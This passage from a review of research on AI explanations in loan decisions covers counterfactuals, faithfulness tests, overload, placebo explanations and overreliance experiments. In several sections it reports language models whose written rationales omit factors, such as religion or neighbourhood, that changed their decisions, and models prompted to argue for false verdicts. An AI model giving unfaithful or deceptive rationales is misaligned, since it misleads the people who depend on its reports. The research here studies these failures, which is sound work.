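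Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to agree on fixed specifications for each sector. That would stop banks from choosing whichever method suits them, but the specification would then determine what stays hidden. In the 60-point example, a rule to show the counterfactual with the fewest changes produces a tie between employment and the postal code. A rule to omit factors that applicants cannot easily change would hide the postal code at every bank. A rule to show every change that would have been enough on its own would reveal both factors.

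*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggested that several diverse counterfactuals are often more informative than the closest one. Barocas and colleagues see a limit to offering several, because each additional explanation reveals more of a model that the company wants to keep secret.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. The provider would then have fewer differing explanations to choose from, although the methods can agree and still all miss something important. Limiting the provider to one method would not fully prevent manipulation either, because researchers have shown that a provider can make explanation methods hide what a model uses.

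Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. In the 60-point example, four invented applications that are identical except for the two factors would be enough:

| | Unflagged postal code | Flagged postal code |
|---|---|---|
| Long employment | 0 points | 0 points |
| Short employment | 0 points | 60 points |

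These results reveal the combination whichever explanation the bank displays. With 200 inputs, there are too many combinations to test them all, but an examiner can start with the most concerning, such as a postal code paired with each other input. The bank could run the same test before buying the tool. Direct testing relies less on the provider's honesty than disclosure does, but the examiner needs access to the model and some assurance that it is the one in use.

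### What language models leave out of their rationales

A language model's rationale can be unfaithful even if the provider did not choose among explanations. Martens and colleagues therefore list unfaithfulness as a separate fault from cherry-picking, which requires someone to choose.

Turpin and colleagues published influential evidence of the problem in 2023. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer or reordered multiple-choice options. The cues could change the models' answers without a matching change in their written reasoning.

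Other researchers have tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. But reasoning that the model does need may still be incomplete. For example, a loan model might have to write out the debt calculation to reach a decision, but also be influenced by the applicant's name without mentioning it.

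Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to give more faithful explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without such reasoning. That comparison used only exam questions with hints about the answer the user favoured, a very different task from deciding on a loan. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that measured rates also vary with the classifier that decides whether a text mentions the influence. If a rationale refers to an applicant's "background", for example, one classifier might count this as a mention of religion and another might not.

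Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. For the loan task, they made two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic applications that differed in only one factor. When the decision changed between versions, they checked whether the model had cited that factor as a reason. Even a remark that the factor played no role counted as citing it.

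Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

The 12.4% is not a typical rate, because Arcuschin and colleagues reported only factors that a model cited in at most 30% of the changed decisions. Models often did cite what influenced them. The model had mentioned the factor in 83% of the entries in the results tables that show no hidden influence. Rationales can reveal some influences, but a factor they omit may still have affected the decision.

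The form of the explanation can also prevent a faithful answer. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real American mortgage applications, each in two versions. Both versions had the same applicant finances, but one contained data for a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. In the most extreme comparison, a Llama model refused 54.7% of the New York applications with data for mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications with data for mostly White ones.

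The models had to justify each refusal with standard codes for reasons such as debt, credit history and collateral. None of the nine codes covered the neighbourhood, so a model could have hinted at its influence only by choosing "other". When a model refused both versions of an application, it also usually gave more reasons for refusing the one from the minority neighbourhood. This happened even with a Mistral model that refused the two versions at nearly equal rates. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help, and some instructions against bias widened the gap. These were small models in an experiment, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the problem at real lenders, but the limited choice of codes would restrict a more capable model in the same way.

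### Products that display a model's reasoning

An employee can use the model's reasoning displayed by a loan tool as a list of points to check, but should not treat it as a complete record. A rationale that omits the postal code is weak evidence that the postal code did not affect the decision. The vendor can supply better evidence by running paired applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and reporting how often a factor changes the decision and how often the rationale mentions it.

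*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) distinguishes factual explanations from faithful ones. For example, a system recommends a spy film because people with similar tastes liked it, but the explanation attributes the recommendation to the film's spy hero. The explanation is factual, because the film does have a spy hero, but it is unfaithful. Similarly, a link from the loan rationale to a line on the payslip lets the employee confirm the income, but not whether the income affected the recommendation. Maes and colleagues call an inaccurate explanation misleading only if it also persuades, which takes experiments with people to establish.

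Some products use a language model only to put a computed explanation into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values. The letter reproduced the values, their direction and their order without error, and gave the length of the loan as the main reason. This improves on a free-form rationale, but the letter is only as informative as the values behind it. If the bank in the 60-point example had compared the applicant with long-employed neighbours, an equally accurate letter would have attributed all 60 points to short employment. The refusal letter also recommended a term closer to 18 months, although SHAP values alone do not show whether that would lead to approval.

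A more thorough solution is to make the displayed reasons part of the decision process. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A logic solver derives the decision from formal criteria and records each step, its assumptions, and the conditions that would reverse the result. Users can inspect these records, override an assumption and run the decision again. A bank could apply a fixed lending rule this way, such as a maximum ratio of debt payments to income, and show the employee the rule that led to the refusal. The explanation would be faithful by design, but still wrong if the software had misread the payslip. A statistical risk score is harder to handle this way because the model learns its weights from data instead of using written rules.

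## How too much explanation hides what matters

An explanation can hide a problem even when every line is faithful, because the employee may never reach the line that reveals it. Chromik and colleagues listed information overload as a deliberate tactic, but designers who only want to be thorough can also overload employees.

People can think about only a few things at once. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites George Miller's 1956 argument that working memory holds about seven items. One item can be a group of facts, known as a chunk. An experienced bank employee may see rent, a car loan and a card balance as a single item, "debts", while a trainee sees three. The same screen can therefore take more effort for one person than for another.

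The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, quotes him and adds that extra information can also make people worse at deciding where to direct their attention. She cites shopping experiments from the 1970s by Jacoby and colleagues, in which participants became worse at picking the best product when they had a lot of information about many brands. Beyond a certain amount of information, they also spent less time on it.

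### When reading stops being worthwhile

A simple calculation in the spirit of Persson's work shows how padding can stop even a sensible person from reading. Suppose the loan tool lists *n* statements about a recommendation, and there is a 20% chance that one of them reveals something damaging, such as the tool's use of an outdated income figure. Finding that statement is worth $50 to the bank. Checking each statement against the file takes a minute and costs $0.50 in wages. The employee works down the list and stops if they find the damaging statement.

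- If there is nothing to find (probability 0.8), the employee checks all *n* statements, which costs 0.5*n*.
- If there is a damaging statement (probability 0.2), it is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. The employee checks (*n* + 1)/2 statements on average, which costs 0.25(*n* + 1).

The expected cost and gain of searching are therefore:

- Expected cost = 0.8 × 0.5*n* + 0.2 × 0.25(*n* + 1) = 0.45*n* + 0.05
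- Expected gain = 0.2 × 50 = 10

Searching a list of 22 statements costs $9.95, which is just worthwhile, but searching 23 costs $10.40, so the employee is better off ignoring the longer list. Reading half the list is no better, because each harmless statement slightly raises the chance that the next one is damaging, so an employee who has good reason to start the search also has good reason to finish it.

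A vendor that must disclose the outdated income figure could put it in a list of eight statements, where the employee would find it. If the vendor added 15 true but irrelevant statements, the employee would read none of the list and miss the figure, even though nobody had lied and the employee had not been careless.

The longest list worth searching depends on the circumstances:

| Situation | Longest list worth searching |
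|---|---|
| As described above | 22 statements |
| Checking costs $2 per statement because other files are waiting | 5 statements |
| The employee puts the chance of a damaging statement at 10% | 10 statements |
| Finding the damaging statement is worth $500 | 222 statements |

Employees who rarely find anything wrong will probably come to think errors are less likely and start ignoring shorter lists. Overload is therefore especially dangerous with tools that are usually right. Putting the important statements first would help. If the employee knew that any damaging statement was among the first three, the search would cost $1.40 however long the list was.

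The calculation assumes that the employee knows the probability, the cost and the value, and recognises the damaging statement on reading it. It also assumes that every statement takes the same time to check and that the employee cannot skim. Real employees would not switch from reading everything to reading nothing at exactly 23 statements. They might also become suspicious when a list of eight grows to 23, and search it more carefully. The general tendency to check less as the list grows is more believable than the exact cutoff.

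Persson models a seller and a buyer. All the seller's messages are true, looking at each one takes the buyer a little effort, and the buyer can examine only two topics closely. If the law forces the seller to disclose an unfavourable fact and sending messages takes almost no effort, the seller keeps adding irrelevant ones, and the buyer ends up worse off. The seller gains from this only if the buyer intends to buy unless something puts them off. If the buyer still needs convincing, the seller benefits from being clear. At the bank, a vendor would have most to gain from overloading employees who accept recommendations by default.

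Overload can also arise in Persson's model when many senders compete for attention, even when none of them wants to confuse anyone. The loan screen might grow in a similar way, with the compliance department adding a warning, the legal department a disclaimer and the vendor a chart. Each addition may be useful, but no one is responsible for the total reading time.

Real disclosures can be far longer than 23 statements. Persson cites a Pew Health Group analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest American banks, which found that the median disclosure document was 111 pages long. A rule requiring short, plain explanations would make such padding harder, but Persson shows that a company can respond by making the product itself more complicated, like a landlord who splits the rent into many small fees. The loan vendor could split one neighbourhood score into thirty inputs that each looked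 too small to matter.

### Explanations that take more effort

The calculation is about whether people stop reading, not whether they find an explanation tiring or make a worse decision. For example, one employee may find a long explanation exhausting but read all of it and decide well. Another may skip it, feel no strain, and still decide well because the tool happens to be right.

Lage and colleagues ran six online experiments to find out what makes explanations hard to use. The tasks concerned meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a set of if-then rules that participants had to use, for example to check whether a recommendation followed from them. The explanations were two to ten lines long and defined one to five new concepts.

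New concepts slowed people down by up to about 20 seconds per question, compared with about 10 seconds for longer explanations. Going from one new concept to five also raised the difficulty rating by roughly 0.7 to 1 point on a five-point scale. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy.

Participants also took longer when a recurring condition had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. This matters for designers who want to shorten a list by grouping inputs. "Neighbourhood" is familiar and probably needs no explanation, but employees would have to learn what a "residential stability index" means.

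The steady accuracy is less reassuring than it looks. Participants could not answer without the explanation, so the experiments could not show whether people would skip it. The researchers also told participants to put accuracy before speed. They recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, and many of those had been rushing. People in a hurry are probably the most likely to stop reading explanations at work. Pay may also have affected the difficulty ratings, since participants who answered more slowly earned less per hour.

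People sometimes prefer the explanation that takes more effort. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people descriptions of the data behind AI systems. At the bank, such a description might list the sources of the old loan records and the groups of applicants missing from them. The researchers compared summaries with detailed versions, each with and without progressive disclosure.

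The detailed versions increased cognitive load, but participants preferred them, rated the systems as fairer and more trustworthy, and felt they understood the systems better. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the load, although it made people feel they had learned more. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* concludes that designers should embrace detail. A project page about the same experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports that participants preferred summaries and that progressive disclosure kept the load low. The published abstract contradicts both statements and is the more reliable source.

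The case for detail rests mainly on how people felt. In their workshop paper, Anik and Bunt report that even detailed explanations imposed only a moderate load, 3.5 on a seven-point scale. They assessed understanding by asking participants to criticise the systems, which they consider a limited measure, and participants made no consequential decisions. Anik and Bunt warn that detail may make people overestimate their understanding, which could lead them to rely too much on the system. Summaries sometimes left participants doubtful, but at the bank, some doubt could be useful if it made an employee check the file.

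### What people read and what they avoid

Even interested readers may focus on one part of an explanation and neglect the rest. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations with explanations on paper. The explanations differed in how accurately they described the recommender and in how much of it they covered. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had chosen it.

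Three of the four participants who understood the system best had received the fullest and most accurate explanations, which the researchers had expected to overwhelm people. Most of those who received a middle version, which the researchers had expected to work best, ranked near the bottom for understanding. Very simplified explanations did not save much trouble, because people noticed that they seemed wrong and trusted them less.

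In a study of a music recommender by Kulesza and colleagues, accurate explanations that covered little of the system led to some of the poorest understanding. These explanations included a complicated sheet about how the recommender chose songs, which participants kept returning to. The researchers suspect that this sheet drew attention away from the explanation of how it chose artists. All the participants also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a complete list of its inputs.

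With only four or five people per version, these differences are suggestive at best. The conditions also favoured long explanations. Participants had up to two hours for at most eight songs, and a researcher regularly asked about the reasons, so they had both the time and a reason to read closely. A bank employee with forty files has much less reason to study a full explanation, although doing so during training could be reasonable.

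Some people avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers, working with real $10,000 loans and an AI's predictions of default risk. *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper, describes the main experiment, in which participants divided a loan between two unemployed borrowers, one whom the AI had classified as low risk and one as high risk. About 80% looked at the risk scores, but only about 45% looked at the explanation when they could.

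In Chan's experiment, participants whose bonus depended on borrowers' repayment were more likely than others to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation. When Chan drew attention to checking for unfairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with neutral pay. The effect faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details.

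When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants more often overrode its profit-maximising recommendation. Those who didn't look at the explanation could take the more profitable option without facing the unfairness. The reading-cost calculation assumes that finding the damaging statement is always worth $50. For these participants, finding it may have had a negative value, in which case even a one-line explanation would be too long. Employees at a bank that ties bonuses to repayment could therefore avoid even a short, faithful explanation.

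This motive probably explains only part of the avoidance, because 10 percentage points is a small share of the roughly 55% who did not look. Some may have seen little use in the explanation. Chan's second experiment suggests people can badly misjudge how useful an explanation is. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

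This information made the explanation more valuable, because participants would now know that the label was misleading if the gap had caused it. But the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher guided them through the reasoning. The bank employee could make the same mistake after hearing the applicant's side of the story. Knowing why there is a gap may feel like enough, but it is a good reason to check how the tool treated the gap.

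### When more detail leads to worse decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest laboratory evidence that extra information can hide a mistake. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some saw how the model calculated each price, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom. In most of the experiments, the model used either two or eight inputs.

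To test whether participants would catch a bad prediction, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, for which the model predicted far too high a price. Participants who could see the model's calculation corrected this price less than those who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median.

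Showing the calculation brought no matching benefit on ordinary apartments. Participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's prices, but those who saw the two-input calculation followed the predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-input model without its calculation. In the terms used for the bank, overreliance rose without any fall in underreliance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In one experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who could see its calculation no longer did worse, probably because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms. In another, some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the calculation again made worse estimates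 if they didn't get the message, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

These results count against two other explanations. The first is that the calculation persuaded people to accept the price, but then pointing out the bathrooms would probably not have removed the difference. The second is that people stayed close to a number they had already given. In the original experiment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, and those who could see the calculation would have guessed a higher price for the odd apartment. The experiment with the red message did not include this step, yet the difference still appeared when there was no message.

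"Information overload" may be too strong a term for the cause, and "distraction" is more cautious. The experiment with the red message used only the two-input model, so people overlooked the layout even though the calculation beside it was very short. The researchers also inferred overload from the price estimates, without recording what people read or how much effort they felt. Participants who saw all eight inputs and their weights made the least accurate estimates of ordinary apartments, which is some evidence that more detail made things worse. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

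At the bank, someone might enter an applicant's yearly salary as a monthly one. An employee who looks at the file could notice that a shop assistant seems to earn $38,000 a month. But the tool's chart would show only that income improved the score a lot, which looks like a good reason to approve the loan. A warning about the unusual income would probably help more than extra bars on the chart.

Shorter explanations carry a different risk, because readers fill in what is missing. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of explanation. Showing participants the model's complete structure did not lead to a high level of understanding. They understood a ranking of the most important features better, but were more likely to draw conclusions it did not support. They also tended to assume that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the most important. An employee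 who reads that longer employment would have led to approval may conclude, without evidence, that short employment was the main reason for the refusal.

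## Laboratory experiments on empty, wrong and persuasive explanations

Experiments that vary only the length of an explanation cannot show how much its content matters. Other researchers have varied the content, giving people explanations that contain no reason, true facts chosen to support a recommendation, false reasons, and wrong answers defended in the style of an expert.

In some of these experiments, participants made decisions, such as whether to switch from their own answer to the AI's. In others, they only rated how much they trusted a system or believed a claim. These ratings are weaker evidence about how a bank employee would decide.

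### Empty explanations

Research on placebo explanations goes back to a photocopier experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978. An experimenter asked people at the machine for permission to go first, giving either no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or a placebo, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the placebo and 94% with the real reason. When it was for twenty pages, the placebo worked no better than giving no reason (24% agreed in both cases), while 42% agreed when given the real reason.

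Writers on AI usually mention only that empty reasons work. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), for instance, cites the experiment as evidence that an explanation can influence behaviour just by being there. The twenty-page request suggests that people listen more closely when agreeing would inconvenience them. This offers the bank little protection, because the employee can accept a recommendation with one click, even if the loan is large.

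*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a nutrition recommender that gave no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one. The placebo led to about as much stated trust as the real explanation. The study measured opinions of the recommender, and with roughly ten people per group, it could easily have missed a difference.

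People may accept a placebo explanation as real because many barely read either kind. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside the explanation, and 87% of those who saw the task did not follow it. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases.

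Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden instruction was a harsh test. It appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them. Participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's own 73%. A quarter of the 283 participants got no explanations, so the suggestions alone may have caused this improvement.

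An employee at the bank who already wants to refuse an applicant would probably skim the tool's reason for refusal. Mistakes that the employee and the tool share would then be the hardest to catch, whatever the explanation contained.

### True facts chosen to support a recommendation

In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney distinguished explanations that promote an item from those that help people judge it. Participants rated a book after seeing only the system's explanation for recommending it, then rated it again after learning more about it. If the first rating was higher, the explanation had oversold the book. A chart of ratings by readers with similar tastes tended to oversell books, whereas keywords from a book's description led to more accurate estimates.

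The ratings were opinions about books, but the researchers could check the first against the second, which is not possible with a single trust rating. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) object in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that Bilgic and Mooney did not compare the explanations with simpler information, such as the book's title or the system's own rating.

A loan tool could oversell an applicant by showing the profit it expects. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study on peer-to-peer lending in which laypeople saw the predicted result of each option in dollars. They relied on the AI more than people who got no explanation or one based on the applicant's features. The increase was largest when the AI was wrong, and participants became worse at telling good recommendations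 from bad ones. The findings are preliminary, but they concern loan decisions. They also make sense because a profit forecast usually depends on the same prediction as the recommendation. If the tool underestimates the risk of default, it will overestimate the profit, and the employee sees two figures that seem to confirm each other.

Selected facts can mislead experts too. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They also created an explanation of it that omitted both and cited factors that experts expect, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. People with expertise in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation as when they saw its actual rules.

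The explanation worked because other facts about a person can predict the ones it left out. Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants live in a flagged postal code, and the bank's model refuses only those 40. If 38 of them are tenants who moved recently, and only 3 of the other 60 are, the rule "refuse tenants who moved recently" matches the model in 95 of 100 cases. An employee could test the rule on old files and find that it nearly always holds. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every one of a model's predictions and still mislead in this way.

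The experts said whether they would trust a model but made no bail decisions. The figure of 9.8 also compares the misleading explanation with full disclosure, so it measures the effect of the omission. The experts might have been fairly trusting without any explanation.

Zhou and Joachims had shown that a program could defend most predictions, including random ones, with true statistics. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested how this kind of defence affects people's decisions. The 162 participants judged things like a person's stroke risk or whether it would rain the next day. They then saw a prediction from a system that guessed at random, and could change their answer. The researchers picked the cases so that half of the predictions were right.

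Some participants also saw an explanation, for example that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. The figure came from real data but had played no part in the prediction. When the system disagreed with a participant's first answer, the explanation roughly doubled the odds that the participant would switch. It raised the share who switched from about 71% to 87% among people with no confidence in their first answer, and from about 10% to 14% among the most confident.

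The effect on the odds is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.04 times (almost no effect) to 4.56 times. Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers and more trusting of the system. No group received a faithful explanation for comparison, and the only faithful one would have been that the system had guessed.

### False explanations

Danry and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, argue for false verdicts on news headlines. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

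| | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 points | −1.72 points |
| Further change when GPT-3 explained the verdict | +0.32 points | −0.72 points |

The wrong verdict caused most of the damage, and the explanation increased that damage by a little under half. Without the verdict-only group, the explanation would have appeared to cause all of it.

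The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, and suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. But deceptive explanations may have moved people further simply because they more often contradicted people's initial ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point when an honest AI confirms it, but down by three when a deceptive AI denies it.

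The content of the explanations also mattered. Some of GPT-3's arguments would not have supported its verdict even if their claims were true. For false headlines, these arguments led to ratings 0.35 points lower than logically valid ones did, which is about as much as explanations had added. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Participants therefore noticed some bad arguments rather than accepting any text in the form of an explanation. However, people who did well on a test of resisting their first impulse were no better protected against deceptive explanations.

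All of these results concern beliefs about headlines that participants could judge only from memory. A bank employee has the applicant's file, which should make false claims easier to catch.

In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants sorted news articles into categories, a task closer to making a decision. When the AI's label was completely wrong, seeing it reduced their agreement with the reference labels from 26% to 18%. Across all articles, their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. This happened whether the AI was right or wrong, and the increase was similar for different types of explanation. Wrong labels may have been enough to mislead people, whatever the explanation.

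An explanation can also be wrong when the recommendation is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination in a study of 160 people. Incorrect explanations made people and AI perform worse together. Participants also picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations, which harmed their work even after they stopped using the AI.

Suppose the bank's tool rightly recommends refusing an applicant who has too much debt, but gives a short employment history as the reason. Following the recommendation does no harm in this case, so it doesn't count as overreliance. But if the employee comes to believe that a short employment history is a good reason to refuse, they may later turn down creditworthy applicants who have just changed jobs. The bank could detect this only by also testing employees on cases without the tool.

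### Expert style and citations

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examined how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and an explanation by a Llama language model. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said whether they based the rating on the explanation, their own knowledge, their general trust in AI, or something else.

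They named the explanation for about 65% of the answers. For these, average trust was 4.53 when the AI was wrong and 4.59 when it was right, which is not a significant difference. Ratings based on people's own knowledge differed much more, as did ratings of easy questions:

| | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Rating based on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
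| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | about 4.5 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

The near-tie in the first row, the paper's most striking result, is partly a product of how the researchers sorted the answers. People who recognise a wrong answer will tend to give their own knowledge as the reason for a low rating, so the ratings based on explanations come largely from questions that people could not judge themselves. Across all the answers, people rated their trust in the right ones about 0.37 points higher than in the wrong ones, which suggests they could tell them apart to some extent, though not well.

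This sorting may also explain why knowledge seems to protect people in Fan and colleagues' study but not in the headline experiment. Danry and colleagues asked people how knowledgeable they felt about a topic, and those who felt more knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly more when the AI gave a deceptive explanation. Fan and colleagues recorded when people said they had used their knowledge, and people probably said this most often when they knew the answer. Actually knowing an applicant's industry may therefore protect an employee more than merely feeling experienced does.

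In nearly every subject, participants trusted explanations with citations or statistics more than explanations without them. They trusted formulas about as much only in mathematics and logic. They generally trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or sympathy. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so much of this trust was unfounded. The employee would do best to open and check any citation. Checking a cited payslip takes seconds, but few employees would look up a journal article on default rates.

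Fan and colleagues also looked for especially vulnerable groups. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, while those over 65 trusted them 1.07 points less. The gap was 0.19 points for people with less formal education and 0.59 for those with a master's degree. The paper also counts people who trusted AI strongly from the start among the most vulnerable. But their trust averaged 4.61 for wrong answers and 5.78 for right ones, a larger gap than among people with less initial trust. They may therefore have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though they trusted both more.

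Several features of the study limit what it says about decision tools:

- Participants rated their trust and made no decisions.
- The researchers had language models rate the explanations for trustworthiness and removed those with the lowest scores. The results therefore describe unusually plausible texts, and an average rationale may persuade less.
- Most of the analyses treated the 40 answers from each person as independent. That makes 205 people look like some 8,200 separate observations, so the differences seem more certain than they are.
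- Nobody saw an answer without an explanation, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer.
- Most of the answers were wrong, and average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Employees whose tool is usually right would have less reason to become suspicious.

Because of the first and last points, people at work would probably be more vulnerable than the ratings suggest if they were busy, or less vulnerable if they were liable for their mistakes. Fan and colleagues note that professionals have different incentives from people recruited online.

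### Experiments that found no gain in accuracy

Honest explanations have often failed to improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They earned a bonus for accuracy.

The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In most earlier studies, the AI had been clearly better than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often, including a poor explanation, would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues list eight such results, including one on predicting loan defaults. In all eight, the AI alone did better than the human and AI together.

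They also compared explanations with a simpler aid that showed only the AI's answer and a confidence figure. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with this aid, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer. Explanations gave no significant benefit on the other tasks either, and those written by a human did no better than the AI's.

These averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If an AI is right in 84% of cases, a gain of 1 point in those cases cancels out a loss of 5.25 points in the rest (0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25).

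When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people did about 5% better with an explanation than with the confidence figure alone. People working alone would not have made most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) likewise found that an AI's prediction improved people's decisions and that adding an explanation had no significant further effect. According to the paper, without a group who saw only the prediction, the researchers would have wrongly credited the explanation with the improvement. A bank would make the same mistake if it compared its new tool only with having no tool.

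Two newer experiments found that explanations had little effect on reliance. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people agreed with an AI's parole decisions in 58.9% of cases without explanations and 56.6% with them. The difference was not significant, but with 48 participants the study could have missed a modest effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which tested about 200 people, neither an explanation of the AI's verdict nor one of its uncertainty changed how confident participants were or how much they said they relied on the AI. Participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was higher.

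Explanations have also reduced overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. On hard mazes, explanations made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Checking whether a suggested route runs into a wall is much easier than solving a large maze.

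*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer, which most explanations do not. That would account for much of the disagreement between the experiments. People could check the mazes, but they could not check the stroke risks in the experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, so they could judge the AI's answers only by how plausible the explanations seemed.

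The bank's tool involves both situations. If it misreads a payslip, an explanation that names the income figure lets the employee find the error. But nothing in the file can confirm the tool's forecast of whether an applicant will repay over the next five years. The same explanation could therefore help employees catch mistakes in the data while leading them to trust the forecast too much.

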